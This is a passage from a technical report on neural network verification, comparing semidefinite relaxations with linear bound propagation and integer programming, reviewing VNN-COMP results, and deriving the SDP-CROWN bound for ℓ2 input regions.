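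The SDP would also have to beat an integer program used for the same purpose. Tjeng and colleagues describe one that maximises or minimises a neuron's input over the exact encoding of the layers before it. The solver's bound improves as it searches and is valid whenever the solver stops, so an integer program can also give tighter intervals than a linear program in a limited time.

### An SDP at the root only

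In experiments by Tjeng and colleagues, a semidefinite method and an integer solver complemented each other on a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. Raghunathan and colleagues had trained this network to have a small semidefinite bound. On average 298 neurons were unstable, and the bounds ruled out none of the rival classes. With a limit of 20 minutes, the integer solver left 16.45% of the images undecided, or 1,645 if the test covered all 10,000 MNIST test images. An earlier semidefinite method certified 372 images on which the integer solver had timed out. The share of images that are misclassified or attackable is at least 14.4%, and combining the two sets of certificates would lower its upper limit from 30.8% to about 27.1%.

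On the hardest tenth of the images, the integer solver explored between about 17,600 and 29,900 nodes, or about one every 0.05 seconds. LayerSDP later verified 84 of 100 images, equal to the PGD upper bound, on what appears to be the same network, but it took 6,643 seconds per image. In that time, the integer solver could have explored about 5.5 times as many nodes as in 20 minutes, enough for about two and a half more levels of a full binary tree. That would probably not have settled most of the undecided images, so a single semidefinite bound looks worthwhile here. The network is a favourable case, though, because its training made the semidefinite bound small.

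Tjeng and colleagues gained more by changing the network. When they set the smallest 80% of first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of second-layer weights to zero and rescaled the rest, the share of undecided images fell from 16.45% to 3.2%. The error on unaltered test images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

### Cuts from a semidefinite constraint

A semidefinite constraint on a matrix P can also supply cuts to a linear program. The constraint requires wᵀPw ≥ 0 for every vector w, and for a fixed w this inequality is linear in the entries of P. If the linear program returns a P with a negative eigenvalue, the corresponding eigenvector gives an inequality that the current solution violates. The solver adds this eigenvector cut and solves the linear program again, starting from the old solution.

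For a single variable x and an entry X standing for x², suppose the linear program returns x = 1 and X = 0. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0) has the eigenvalue −0.62, and its eigenvector gives the cut X ≥ 1.24x − 0.38. This is the tangent to the parabola X = x² at x = 0.62. At x = 1 the cut only requires X to be at least 0.85, while the parabola has height 1, so the solver needs more tangents to bring the bound closer to the parabola. These tangents limit X from below, unlike the chords in BaBSDP, which limit it from above.

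The obstacle for networks is the number of variables. The big-M encoding has no entries for products, so the solver would have to add them. For the network with 784 inputs and five hidden layers of 100 neurons, the single-matrix SDP has 826,255 distinct entries, while the big-M encoding has 1,284 inputs and neuron outputs and at most 500 binary variables. RLT-SDP and the method of Ma and Sojoudi instead add linear cuts to an SDP that already contains the products.

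### Mixed-integer semidefinite programs

The most direct combination keeps both the binary variables and the matrix. A mixed-integer SDP, in the form that *The SCIP Optimization Suite 9.0* (2024) uses, minimises a linear function of y₁, …, y_m subject to

A¹y₁ + … + Aᵐy_m − A⁰ ⪰ 0,

where the Aᵏ are fixed symmetric matrices, ⪰ 0 means positive semidefinite, and some of the variables must be integers. For a network, these variables would be the entries of P and the indicators s, with the big-M inequalities as extra linear constraints.

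*Solving Sparse Mixed-Integer Quadratic Problems* (2025) applies semidefinite branch-and-bound to power generation planning. It points out that the gap between the bound and the best solution may stay open even after the solver has fixed all the discrete variables, because the electrical network equations remain nonlinear. A ReLU network over a box doesn't have this problem, because once every s is fixed, the big-M inequalities make each ReLU linear and the relaxation at that node is exact. BaBSDP lacks this property because its splits never fix a neuron's state.

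According to the same source, no commercial solver handles integer variables together with semidefinite constraints. The open-source solver SCIP-SDP does. By default, it solves an SDP at every node, but it can instead solve linear programs and add eigenvector cuts.

### The Max-Cut relaxation

In Max-Cut, each vertex i gets a value xᵢ of 1 or −1 depending on its group. An edge between i and j with weight w contributes w(1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2, which is w if the ends are in different groups and 0 otherwise. Like the SDP for networks, the relaxation replaces the products xᵢxⱼ with the entries of a matrix X and drops the rank-one condition. The diagonal entries of X equal 1 because xᵢ² = 1. Since Max-Cut is a maximisation problem, the SDP gives an upper bound.

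Solvers strengthen this bound with triangle inequalities. The sum of three values that are each 1 or −1 is odd, so its square is at least 1. Expanding (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² ≥ 1 gives

X₁₂ + X₁₃ + X₂₃ ≥ −1,

which says that a division can cut at most two edges of a triangle. Changing the signs of the variables gives three more inequalities for the same three vertices. The same argument works for any odd number of vertices and for other odd integer weights, and the resulting constraints are called hypermetric inequalities.

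A graph with 100 vertices has 646,800 triangle inequalities, too many to include in one SDP. Biq Mac, which Rendl, Rinaldi and Wiegele published in 2010, gives some of them nonnegative multipliers and moves them into the objective, much as β brings a split into a backward pass. What remains is the basic SDP, whose only equations fix the diagonal. Any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound. The solver repeats these steps:

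1. Solve the basic SDP with the current multipliers. This gives a bound and a matrix X.
2. Search X for violated triangle inequalities, add them, and drop those that no longer affect the bound.
3. Update the multipliers with a bundle method, which uses the results of several earlier rounds to choose the next step.
4. Stop if the bound is low enough to prune the node or has stopped improving.

An interior-point solver can handle the basic SDP quickly because each equation involves a single diagonal entry. The linear system at each step therefore has only as many rows as the graph has vertices.

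BiqCrunch, by Krislock, Malick and Roupin, adds a small quadratic term that makes the bound a smooth function of the multipliers, so it can use a faster quasi-Newton method. Hrga and Povh's *MADAM* (2020) uses the alternating direction method of multipliers, an augmented-Lagrangian method that updates the matrix and the multipliers in turn. It also adds a selection of hypermetric inequalities. Hrga and Povh report that updating the corresponding multipliers in a way that needs less computation made their solver faster than the best existing ones. They also built a version that runs on many processors.

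### Dense and sparse graphs

The alternative is linear branch-and-cut, which has one variable per edge, equal to 1 if the division cuts the edge. Its cutting planes are the triangle inequalities or their extension to longer cycles. Two graphs with 100 vertices and unit weights show when each relaxation is strong.

| Graph | Largest cut | Linear program with triangle inequalities | Basic SDP | SDP with triangle inequalities |
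|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph, 4,950 edges | 2,500 | 3,300 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Twenty separate 5-cycles, 100 edges | 80 | 80 | 90.5 | 80 |

On the complete graph with 100 vertices, the linear program can set every edge to 2/3, which satisfies all the triangle inequalities and gives a bound of 3,300. The SDP represents the vertices as unit vectors. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative, which alone limits the cut to 100²/4 = 2,500. On a 5-cycle, any division leaves at least one edge uncut, so the maximum cut is 4. The linear program gives this bound exactly, while the basic SDP can spread the vectors evenly and reach 4.52.

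Sparse graphs also keep the linear program small. A square grid with 10,000 vertices has 19,800 edges, but its SDP matrix has 50 million distinct entries. Barahona and Mahjoub proved that the linear program with all cycle inequalities is exact for planar graphs such as this grid. On dense graphs, the linear program loses both advantages. Rendl and colleagues reported that Biq Mac could solve graphs of any density with up to 100 vertices in reasonable time, and that it did well on dense graphs where linear programming methods failed.

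### SCIP-SDP's two kinds of node

Max-Cut has its own specialised solvers, while SCIP-SDP accepts any mixed-integer SDP. Its developers tested it on 184 such problems, with and without a technique for exploiting symmetry. On the 168 that both versions solved, the version with the technique averaged 761 nodes and 90.8 seconds (shifted geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme cases), a ratio of roughly 0.12 seconds per node. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, BaBSDP's SDPs took an estimated 29 to 738 seconds each, so SCIP-SDP's nodes must involve much smaller matrices.

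Whether linear or semidefinite nodes are faster depends on the instance, according to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 9.0*. Published comparisons also disagree, as *The Chvátal-Gomory Procedure for Integer SDPs with Applications in Combinatorial Optimization* (2022) explains. Kobayashi and Takano, who start from an integer linear program and add cuts for the semidefinite constraint, found their method faster than SCIP-SDP. A later comparison found SCIP-SDP much faster on average. The first comparison used an older version of SCIP-SDP with the solver DSDP, and the second used an improved version with MOSEK, so the software may explain as much of the difference as the type of node.

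SCIP-SDP also extracts reusable linear information from its semidefinite nodes. The dual solution of a node's SDP contains a positive semidefinite matrix X̂. The inner product of two positive semidefinite matrices cannot be negative, so

⟨X̂, A¹⟩y₁ + … + ⟨X̂, Aᵐ⟩y_m ≥ ⟨X̂, A⁰⟩

holds for every feasible y. The solver stores this inequality and uses it to narrow the ranges of variables in other nodes. This reduced both the running time and the number of nodes by about 8%. The gain is small, but the step from a semidefinite solution to a linear inequality adds almost no computation.

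*Enabling Research through the SCIP Optimization Suite 8.0* (2023) notes that SDPs are harder to solve accurately than linear programs, and that in rare cases SCIP-SDP's lower bound can exceed the value of a known solution. In a planning problem, this might mean a slightly suboptimal plan, but a lower bound above the true margin could make a verifier accept a false property as proven. A verifier built on SCIP-SDP would need to correct each bound for numerical error before using it to prune a node. β-CROWN has less of this problem because any admissible α and β give a valid bound, apart from rounding errors.

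### What carries over to networks

Max-Cut's SDPs are much smaller than those of image classifiers, and its linear alternatives are slower than bound propagation.

| | Max-Cut, 100 vertices | MNIST network, five hidden layers of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in the SDP matrix | 100 | 1,285 |
| Equations in the basic SDP | 100 | 2,785 |
| Linear alternative | Linear program with a selection of 646,800 triangle inequalities | Backward pass with 119,000 multiplications |

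Basic matrix operations, such as factorisation, take time that grows with the cube of the matrix's size, so the network needs about 2,000 times as much computation as the graph. Branching also shrinks the Max-Cut problem, because deciding whether two vertices belong to the same group merges them into one and removes a row from the matrix. A ReLU split can also remove a neuron's row, but it can't remove the 785 of the network's 1,285 rows that belong to its inputs and the constant 1.

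The effect of density partly carries over to neural networks. In a fully connected layer, all neurons share the same inputs, and the semidefinite bound is tighter because it relates them to each other, as it does the vertices of a complete graph. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this advantage grows with the size of the layer when the weights are random. A convolutional neuron reads only a small patch of the image and shares inputs with few others in its layer. By analogy with sparse graphs, the semidefinite bound should have a smaller advantage there, although deeper layers combine the patches.

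The root SDP bound is less dependable for networks than for Max-Cut. When a graph's weights are nonnegative, Goemans and Williamson's theorem guarantees that the basic SDP bound is at most about 14% above the largest cut. The network SDP has no comparable guarantee, and its gap tends to grow with the network's depth. If a graph's weights are integers, a Max-Cut solver can also round its bound down and prune a node once the bound is less than 1 above the best known cut. A verifier cannot round a slightly negative bound up to zero, because a margin can be any real number.

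A verifier has one advantage over a Max-Cut solver because it needs only the sign of the minimum margin, not its exact value. This helps loose bounds most, since a quick linear bound may already be positive when the true margin is large, making a tighter bound unnecessary.

Networks with a few dozen inputs and narrow, fully connected layers resemble the Max-Cut instances most closely, because their matrices have around a hundred rows and the neurons in each layer share all their inputs. But linear methods are also strong on these networks, since a GPU can bound thousands of small nodes at once and input splits still work well with few inputs. The SDP with splits did best in Anderson and colleagues' tests on the breast cancer network, but they compared the methods at equal numbers of splits, not equal running time.

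## What the verification competitions show

Most of the comparisons so far come from papers that present one of the methods being compared. The results for the other methods were copied or rerun, often on different machines. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, is a fairer comparison because the organisers have run all the tools on the same queries since 2021.

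### The 2026 rules

A query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Each team chooses one of three Amazon cloud machines of about the same price. One has 64 virtual processor cores, 256 gigabytes of memory and no GPU, and the other two have a GPU with 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory. A team with an interior-point SDP solver could pick the machine without a GPU, which is much like the 32-core machine used to run BaBSDP.

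Time limits are a bigger obstacle. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its limits, which should add up to at most six hours, though those for two of the 24 benchmarks in the main ("regular") track add up to 15.0 and 11.5 hours. The average limit over all 3,373 regular queries is 141 seconds, while BaBSDP averaged at least 284 seconds per image on each of its seven networks.

A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total. The penalty matters for SDP solvers, which are more prone to numerical errors, because a false proof cancels the points from fifteen correct answers if another tool finds a counterexample.

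In earlier years, too, teams chose their settings before the final tests became public, so they could not tune their tools to those tests. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) and *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describe this rule and the equal-cost machines on which the tools ran.

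### What the leading tools compute

Thirteen tools took part in 2026. These are the top four in the regular track.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | Linear bound propagation, cuts, branch-and-bound |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | Linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, integer programming, branch-and-bound |
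| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | Zonotopes, branch-and-bound on inputs or ReLUs |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | Clause learning with linear abstractions |

A zonotope is a centre point plus a weighted sum of noise terms, each between −1 and 1. Neurons that depend on the same input share its noise terms, so a zonotope can capture cancellation that interval arithmetic misses. A star set describes the possible values with linear inequalities, such as those of the triangle relaxation. NeuralSAT's search method comes from solvers for logical formulas. When it finds that a combination of ReLU states is impossible, it records a clause that rules the combination out in the rest of the search, much like the cuts in BICCOS.

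Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, and it scored within 3% of the winner. All four tools ran on the machine with the 24-gigabyte GPU. None of the thirteen tool descriptions mentions a semidefinite bound. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch-and-bound.

The scores are somewhat noisy. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly declared everything safe would have lost few points. The results don't show whether ACT's proofs are sound, but its claims lowered α,β-CROWN's score by 38.5 points. α,β-CROWN lost another 17 points on a benchmark designed to expose unsound tools, where it gave one wrong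 answer.

### How much a verifier can prove without branching

Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample with PGD, then runs one CROWN pass, then CROWN with optimised slopes. If the bound is still negative, it returns "unknown". It never branches, and it ran on the machine without a GPU.

SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% of α,β-CROWN's total, and 544 proofs, or 27%. The share of proofs varies a lot between benchmarks.

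| Benchmark | Network type | Proofs by SuperSimple | Proofs by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare | Malware classifiers | 120 | 121 |
| Dist Shift | Image generator plus MNIST classifier | 53 | 64 |
| CORA | Seven layers of 250 neurons | 21 | 25 |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 54 | 139 |
| safeNLP | Sentence classifiers | 161 | 418 |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual networks | 0 | 127 |
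| TinyImageNet | Residual network | 0 | 139 |

The last two rows contain zeros because the proposers had already discarded every image that plain CROWN could verify. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) gives figures from before this filtering. On the largest of the CIFAR-100 networks, 39.31% of the test images survived the PGD attack, and plain CROWN verified 29.89%, or about three quarters of the survivors, in a single linear pass. The network had been trained partly to optimise such bounds, so other networks would do worse.

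An SDP could help only with the other 1,438 proofs, most of which α,β-CROWN obtained by branching, and with the queries that nobody solved. No competition entry computes a semidefinite bound at the root, so the results don't show how many of these queries such a bound would settle.

### The earlier competitions

The first competition, in 2020, had no ranking. SAIL (2020), a research group at Imperial College London, entered Venus, which uses integer programming, and VeriNet, which uses a form of linear bound propagation. Both tools were entered again in 2021, and Alessio Lomuscio, a co-author of RLT-SDP, IterSDP and BaBSDP, was on both teams.

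VeriNet came second in VNN-COMP 2021, with about 705 points to α,β-CROWN's 779 (Bak, Liu and Johnson, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, 2021). It also won the category for fully connected MNIST networks (SAIL, *Verinet wins the Second Highest Score Award*, 2021). That category used input boxes with half-widths of 0.03 and 0.05. Its networks had two, four or six layers of 256 neurons and closely resemble those on which LayerSDP beat the linear relaxations in the same year. But the time limits were two to five minutes, and LayerSDP usually takes longer than that per image. Researchers who had access to both semidefinite and linear methods entered the linear ones.

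In the competitions of 2021, 2022, 2025 and 2026, no team described its tool as SDP-based. The only unclear case is NV.jl, a 2021 entry adapted from a toolbox of many algorithms. Its description does not specify which algorithm it ran. It attempted two benchmarks and scored 48 points.

α,β-CROWN won all four of these competitions, but it changed considerably between them.

| Year | Runners-up | Notable methods in the winner |
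|---|---|---|
| 2021 | VeriNet, then ERAN and OVAL | Optimised slopes and split multipliers; integer programs for neuron bounds |
| 2022 | MN-BaB, VeriNet | Cuts from an integer solver |
| 2025 | NeuralSAT, PyRAT | Cuts from the search tree; other nonlinearities; clipping of the input region |
| 2026 | Vibecheck, PyRAT | The 2025 methods, with further development |

Most of these additions tighten the bounds and still allow large batches. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the α,β-CROWN team says that clipping cut the problem size and running time by more than half on networks that certify the stability of a controller.

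In 2021 the team tightened neuron intervals with integer programs, which is the closest precedent for tightening them with an SDP. The programs were slow and ran on the CPU. The team solved them before branching, for as many neurons as time allowed, and this helped on some benchmarks even though the GPU machine had a weak CPU.

### What the benchmarks leave out

On an ℓ2 ball, an SDP can prove in one node a property that takes thousands of nodes with triangle bounds. The competition offers few chances to see this advantage. For about 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, the proposers describe an input region with a separate range for each coordinate or an ℓ∞ limit. None of the other descriptions specifies an ℓ2 region. The Dist Shift proposers mention a ball around a point in the generator's input space but do not give its norm, and one benchmark uses rings between two level sets of a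 stability function.

The file format required until this year encouraged box-shaped input sets because it could not express even general linear constraints between inputs. Its successor, VNN-LIB 2.0, handles nonlinear operations, which should make it possible to state a ball directly. Proposers could work around the old format by building the missing operations into the network. The team behind a power-grid benchmark did this with sines and cosines, and an SDP team could have added a layer that computes the squared length of the input change.

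Many of the networks are also too large for most SDP methods. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that networks and specifications grew every year from 2020 to 2022. The largest CIFAR-100 network has 286,820 ReLUs. A single semidefinite matrix for it would have about 290,000 rows and take about 670 gigabytes in double precision. The matrix is symmetric, so only half of it needs to be stored, but even that would exceed the memory of every machine the competition offered. First-order solvers such as SDP-FO don't store the matrix, but they are far too slow for these time limits.

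Nine of the 24 regular benchmarks include nonlinear operations other than the ReLU, such as sigmoids, softmax, max pooling and sign functions, so a tool that handled only ReLU networks would miss out on as many as 900 points. The SDP verifiers in the earlier sections rely on an exact quadratic description of the ReLU. Some of the other operations have one too. For instance, y is the maximum of a and b exactly when y ≥ a, y ≥ b and (y − a)(y − b) = 0. A sigmoid has no exact description of this kind, because it involves an exponential, so an SDP would have to approximate it.

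### Did SDP lose on merit?

The four competitions above did not test SDP methods, because nobody entered one. The rules did not exclude them, and in 2022 a specialised tool called FastBATLLNN entered only the one benchmark it could handle and finished ninth of eleven. But the scoring gives specialised tools little reward. Six benchmarks in 2026 consist of ReLU networks with fully connected layers and at most 100 inputs, which suit an SDP best. A perfect result on all six would earn 600 points and eleventh place, behind SuperSimple.

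These six benchmarks are also the best evidence for the view that linear bounds deserve their lead. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 1,490 queries. The safeNLP networks, with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons, are much like the breast cancer classifier on which Anderson and colleagues' SDP with splits did best. The SDP's matrix would have only 159 rows, and the method might well be fast enough for the 20-second limit, but it could not solve more queries than the linear verifiers did.

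The CORA benchmark suggests the opposite. Its fully connected networks have 1,750 hidden neurons, and the two leading tools both left 28 of its 180 queries unsolved. α,β-CROWN proved only four more properties than SuperSimple, so branching achieved little in the time available. The time limits average 30 seconds because the proposers wanted to encourage fast verification. LayerSDP took 3,180 seconds per image on a network with 1,000 neurons, so it could not have finished within these limits. With an hour per query, both LayerSDP and α,β-CROWN might have proved some of the 28.

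The competitions are therefore good evidence against solving an SDP at every node when the input region is a box and the time limit is a few minutes. They provide little evidence about balls, or about medium-sized networks with time limits of an hour or more. SDP developers are partly responsible for the lack of evidence on medium-sized networks, since any team can propose a benchmark and the rules allow one with six queries of an hour each.

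### Queries that stay open after 1,000 seconds

A 2026 benchmark collects queries that are hard for the best linear verifier. Kaulen trained six convolutional networks, three ordinary and three wider, with a recent method for certified robustness. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out.

The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy. It shows the highest value that a perfect verifier could reach.

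| Dataset and half-width | Network | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

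On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the ordinary network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide one's, but the wide network has more than twice as many timeouts, so its true robust accuracy could be higher. In all three pairs the ranges overlap, so the results don't show which network is more robust. The network with the higher certified accuracy may just be easier to verify.

For each network, Kaulen drew ten queries for the competition, including three that had timed out at 1,000 seconds. The competition's time limits average 360 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 queries, proving 27 and finding counterexamples to 11. Vibecheck solved 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but proved no queries.

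Tighter bounds could help here, but existing SDP methods are poorly suited to these problems because the input regions are boxes, the layers are convolutional, and a TinyImageNet input has thousands of coordinates. The 2,994 instances that timed out used 832 hours of computing. SDP-FO needed 25 hours per image on smaller CIFAR-10 networks, and at that rate it would take more than eight years on the same instances.

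More time alone would not help much either, since with ten times as long, α,β-CROWN could search only about 3.3 more levels of a full binary tree. Some of the open queries probably have counterexamples that PGD missed, and no bound can prove those queries.

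## SDP-CROWN: a semidefinite bound turned into a linear one

Existing SDP solvers are too slow for the competition's time limits. SDP-CROWN (Chiu et al., 2025) solves no SDP while it runs. It performs the same backward pass as α-CROWN, which is linear bound propagation with optimised slopes and no branching. Chiu and colleagues used semidefinite programming only to derive a formula that improves the constant term in each layer's linear bound.

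SDP-CROWN is designed for ℓ2 regions. Researchers use these regions to describe small changes to an image and also semantic changes, such as different lighting or a different pose. For semantic changes, the region lies in the input space of a generative network that produces the image.

### What a box around a ball loses

A backward pass produces a linear function aᵀx + b and minimises it exactly over the ball, so the looseness in the bound comes from b, which accumulates the constant terms of the upper lines. Each line is computed from one neuron's interval [l, u], and the intervals of a layer together form a box.

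The smallest box around a ball of radius ρ in n dimensions has corners at distance √n · ρ from the centre. For a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072, the corners are 55 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. The lines must hold at these corners, although no input in the region comes near them.

When a layer's inputs lie in a ball around zero, each upper line touches its ReLU only at the two ends of the interval. At most one coordinate can reach an end at a time, and when one does, all the other lines lie strictly above their ReLUs. A lower constant would make the bound invalid for some single neuron, but the bound on the sum over the whole layer can still hold, and the backward pass uses only that sum.

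### Deriving the new constant

Let the ball have centre x̂ and radius ρ, and let c be the coefficients that the backward pass has assigned to the layer's outputs. The pass needs a slope vector g and a constant h with

cᵀReLU(x) ≥ gᵀx + h for every x in the ball.

For a fixed g, the best h is the minimum of cᵀReLU(x) − gᵀx over the ball. This problem is non-convex, so Chiu and colleagues bound it with an SDP relaxation from *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022).

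The relaxation splits x into a positive part u and a negative part v, so that x = u − v with u ≥ 0, v ≥ 0 and uᵢvᵢ = 0 for every neuron. The ReLU's output is then simply u, and the objective becomes the sum of (cᵢ − gᵢ)uᵢ + gᵢvᵢ. Since one of the two parts is always zero, xᵢ² = uᵢ² + vᵢ², and the ball constraint becomes

Σ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²) − 2x̂ᵀ(u − v) ≤ ρ² − ‖x̂‖².

The SDP replaces uᵢ² with a new variable Uᵢ, vᵢ² with Vᵢ, and the product uᵢvᵢ with 0. For each neuron, it requires the matrix with rows (1, uᵢ, vᵢ), (uᵢ, Uᵢ, 0) and (vᵢ, 0, Vᵢ) to be positive semidefinite. Neither the objective nor the ball constraint contains products of variables from different neurons, so the relaxation uses n 3×3 matrices, connected only by the ball constraint, instead of one large matrix.

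The next step is the dual problem, in which any admissible multipliers give a valid lower bound. Let λ be the multiplier of the ball constraint. Moving that constraint into the objective changes the coefficients of uᵢ and vᵢ to

aᵢ = cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ and bᵢ = gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ.

The zero entry lets each 3 × 3 matrix separate into two 2 × 2 matrices, one for the active case and one for the inactive case. The dual then maximises

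−½ [λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + Σμᵢ]

subject to two conditions per neuron. The matrices with rows (μᵢ, aᵢ − sᵢ), (aᵢ − sᵢ, λ) and (μᵢ, bᵢ − tᵢ), (bᵢ − tᵢ, λ) must be positive semidefinite, where sᵢ and tᵢ are the nonnegative multipliers of uᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢ ≥ 0.

A symmetric 2 × 2 matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its diagonal entries and its determinant are nonnegative. The conditions therefore reduce to

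λμᵢ ≥ (aᵢ − sᵢ)² and λμᵢ ≥ (bᵢ − tᵢ)².

The bound is best when every μᵢ is as small as possible. If aᵢ is positive, choosing sᵢ = aᵢ makes the first condition trivial. If aᵢ is negative, the best choice is sᵢ = 0. The same holds for bᵢ and tᵢ, so the smallest μᵢ is min{aᵢ, bᵢ, 0}²/λ. Substituting this gives the main theorem of the paper, which holds for every g and every λ > 0:

h(g, λ) = −½ [λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + (1/λ) Σ min{aᵢ, bᵢ, 0}²].

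SDP-CROWN keeps only one number λ per layer from the SDP. Evaluating the formula takes a few operations per neuron, and a verifier can improve λ by gradient ascent along with the slopes α. The bound is still valid if the ascent stops early, as with β-CROWN.

The formula also has an elementary proof. Adding λ/2 times the ball constraint to the objective splits the problem into a separate minimisation for each neuron, of either aᵢu + λu²/2 or bᵢv + λv²/2 over nonnegative values. The minimum is −min{aᵢ, bᵢ, 0}²/(2λ). If the relaxation had ignored the condition uᵢvᵢ = 0, both terms could be negative at once and their minima would add up.

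### The two-neuron network again

The example network from the start of this report has z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and margin 2.6 − y₁ − y₂. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and this box fits in a ball of radius √2 around zero. Since z₁² + z₂² = 2(x₁² + x₂²), the vector of neuron inputs (z₁, z₂) lies in a ball of radius 2 around zero.

The upper lines have slope ½, so g = (−½, −½), and their constants add up to −2. This gave the earlier bound of 0.6 − x₁, which is −0.4 at worst. With ρ = 2 and x̂ = 0, the new constant is

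−½ [4λ + 1/(2λ)].

At λ = ½ this is −1.5, which already raises the lowest margin to 0.1 and proves the property. The best choice is λ ≈ 0.35, where the constant is −√2 and

margin ≥ 2.6 − √2 − (z₁ + z₂)/2 ≈ 1.19 − x₁ ≥ 0.19.

This equals the optimum of the full SDP on the same problem, and it took one backward pass.

### Exact at zero, and at most √n better

For a ball around zero, the best λ has a closed form, and the constant becomes

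h = −ρ ‖min{c − g, g, 0}‖₂,

with the minimum taken entry by entry. Chiu and colleagues prove that this is exact. No larger constant is valid for that slope, because it equals the true minimum of cᵀReLU(x) − gᵀx over the ball. In the proof, each neuron takes whichever state, active or inactive, lowers the objective more per unit of length. What remains is a linear function of a vector of length at most ρ, and its minimum is −ρ times the Euclidean length of its coefficients.

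With α-CROWN's slopes, the old constant is −ρ‖g₋‖₁ and the new one is −ρ‖g₋‖₂, where g₋ keeps the negative entries of g and sets the rest to zero. The ℓ₁ norm is between 1 and √n times the ℓ₂ norm, so the constant improves by at most a factor of √n. A hundred equal negative entries give a factor of 10, and a single negative entry gives no improvement. In describing their experiments, Chiu and colleagues call √n the minimum improvement guaranteed by the theory, but by their theorem it is the maximum.

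The factor applies only to the constant, not the whole bound. In the earlier ball-and-box example with 16 inputs, the constant shrinks from −8 to −2, while the lower bound on −(y₁ + … + y₁₆) rises from −10 to the exact value of −4.

When the ball isn't centered at zero, the new constant can be worse than the old one. For example, a single neuron with input between −1 and 3 has a one-dimensional ball with center x̂ = 1 and radius ρ = 2. For the coefficient −1, the triangle's upper line has slope ¾ and gives the constant −0.75. With the same slope, the formula's best value is −0.875, at λ = ¼. The plain SDP has the same weakness.

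A verifier can avoid this loss by computing both constants and keeping the larger, since both are valid for the same slope. In an appendix, Chiu and colleagues derive a stronger bound by adding each neuron's triangle inequality to the SDP. This adds one multiplier τᵢ per neuron and leaves the rest of the derivation unchanged. Optimising the extra multipliers still takes little compute. In the example, τ = ¼ restores the constant −0.75.

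### Carrying the ball through the layers

The formula needs a ball around the inputs of every ReLU layer, and the verification problem supplies only the first one. A weight matrix W can lengthen a vector by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖₂, which is its largest singular value. A ReLU layer never moves two vectors further apart. The inputs of layer k therefore lie in a ball of radius

ρₖ = ‖Wₖ‖₂ · … · ‖W₁‖₂ · ρ

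around the values that the network computes for the unperturbed image. A product of norms like this is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input.

Chiu and colleagues give the centre of the ball as Wₖ⋯W₁x̂, which leaves out the ReLUs and is correct only if they are all active at x̂. Suppose both weights of a two-layer network equal 1, x̂ = −1 and ρ = ½. The first neuron is always inactive, so the second layer's input is always 0, but the formula gives a range of −1.5 to −0.5. A verifier that used this ball could return a false proof. The omission is probably a notational slip, since the correct centre takes only one forward pass to compute.

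Given a ball for each layer, the usual backward pass takes the slopes from α-CROWN at every ReLU layer, replaces the constant with h(g, λ) and substitutes the weights. In the experiments, the Adam optimiser adjusts all α and λ jointly for 300 steps. The theorem allows the optimiser to choose g freely, but the published method keeps α-CROWN's slopes.

The balls can be much too large, partly because multiplying the norms amounts to assuming that every layer stretches the same direction the most. If the first matrix doubles x₁ and halves x₂ and the second does the reverse, the two together leave every vector unchanged, but the product of their norms is 4. Six layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, would multiply the radius by 64.

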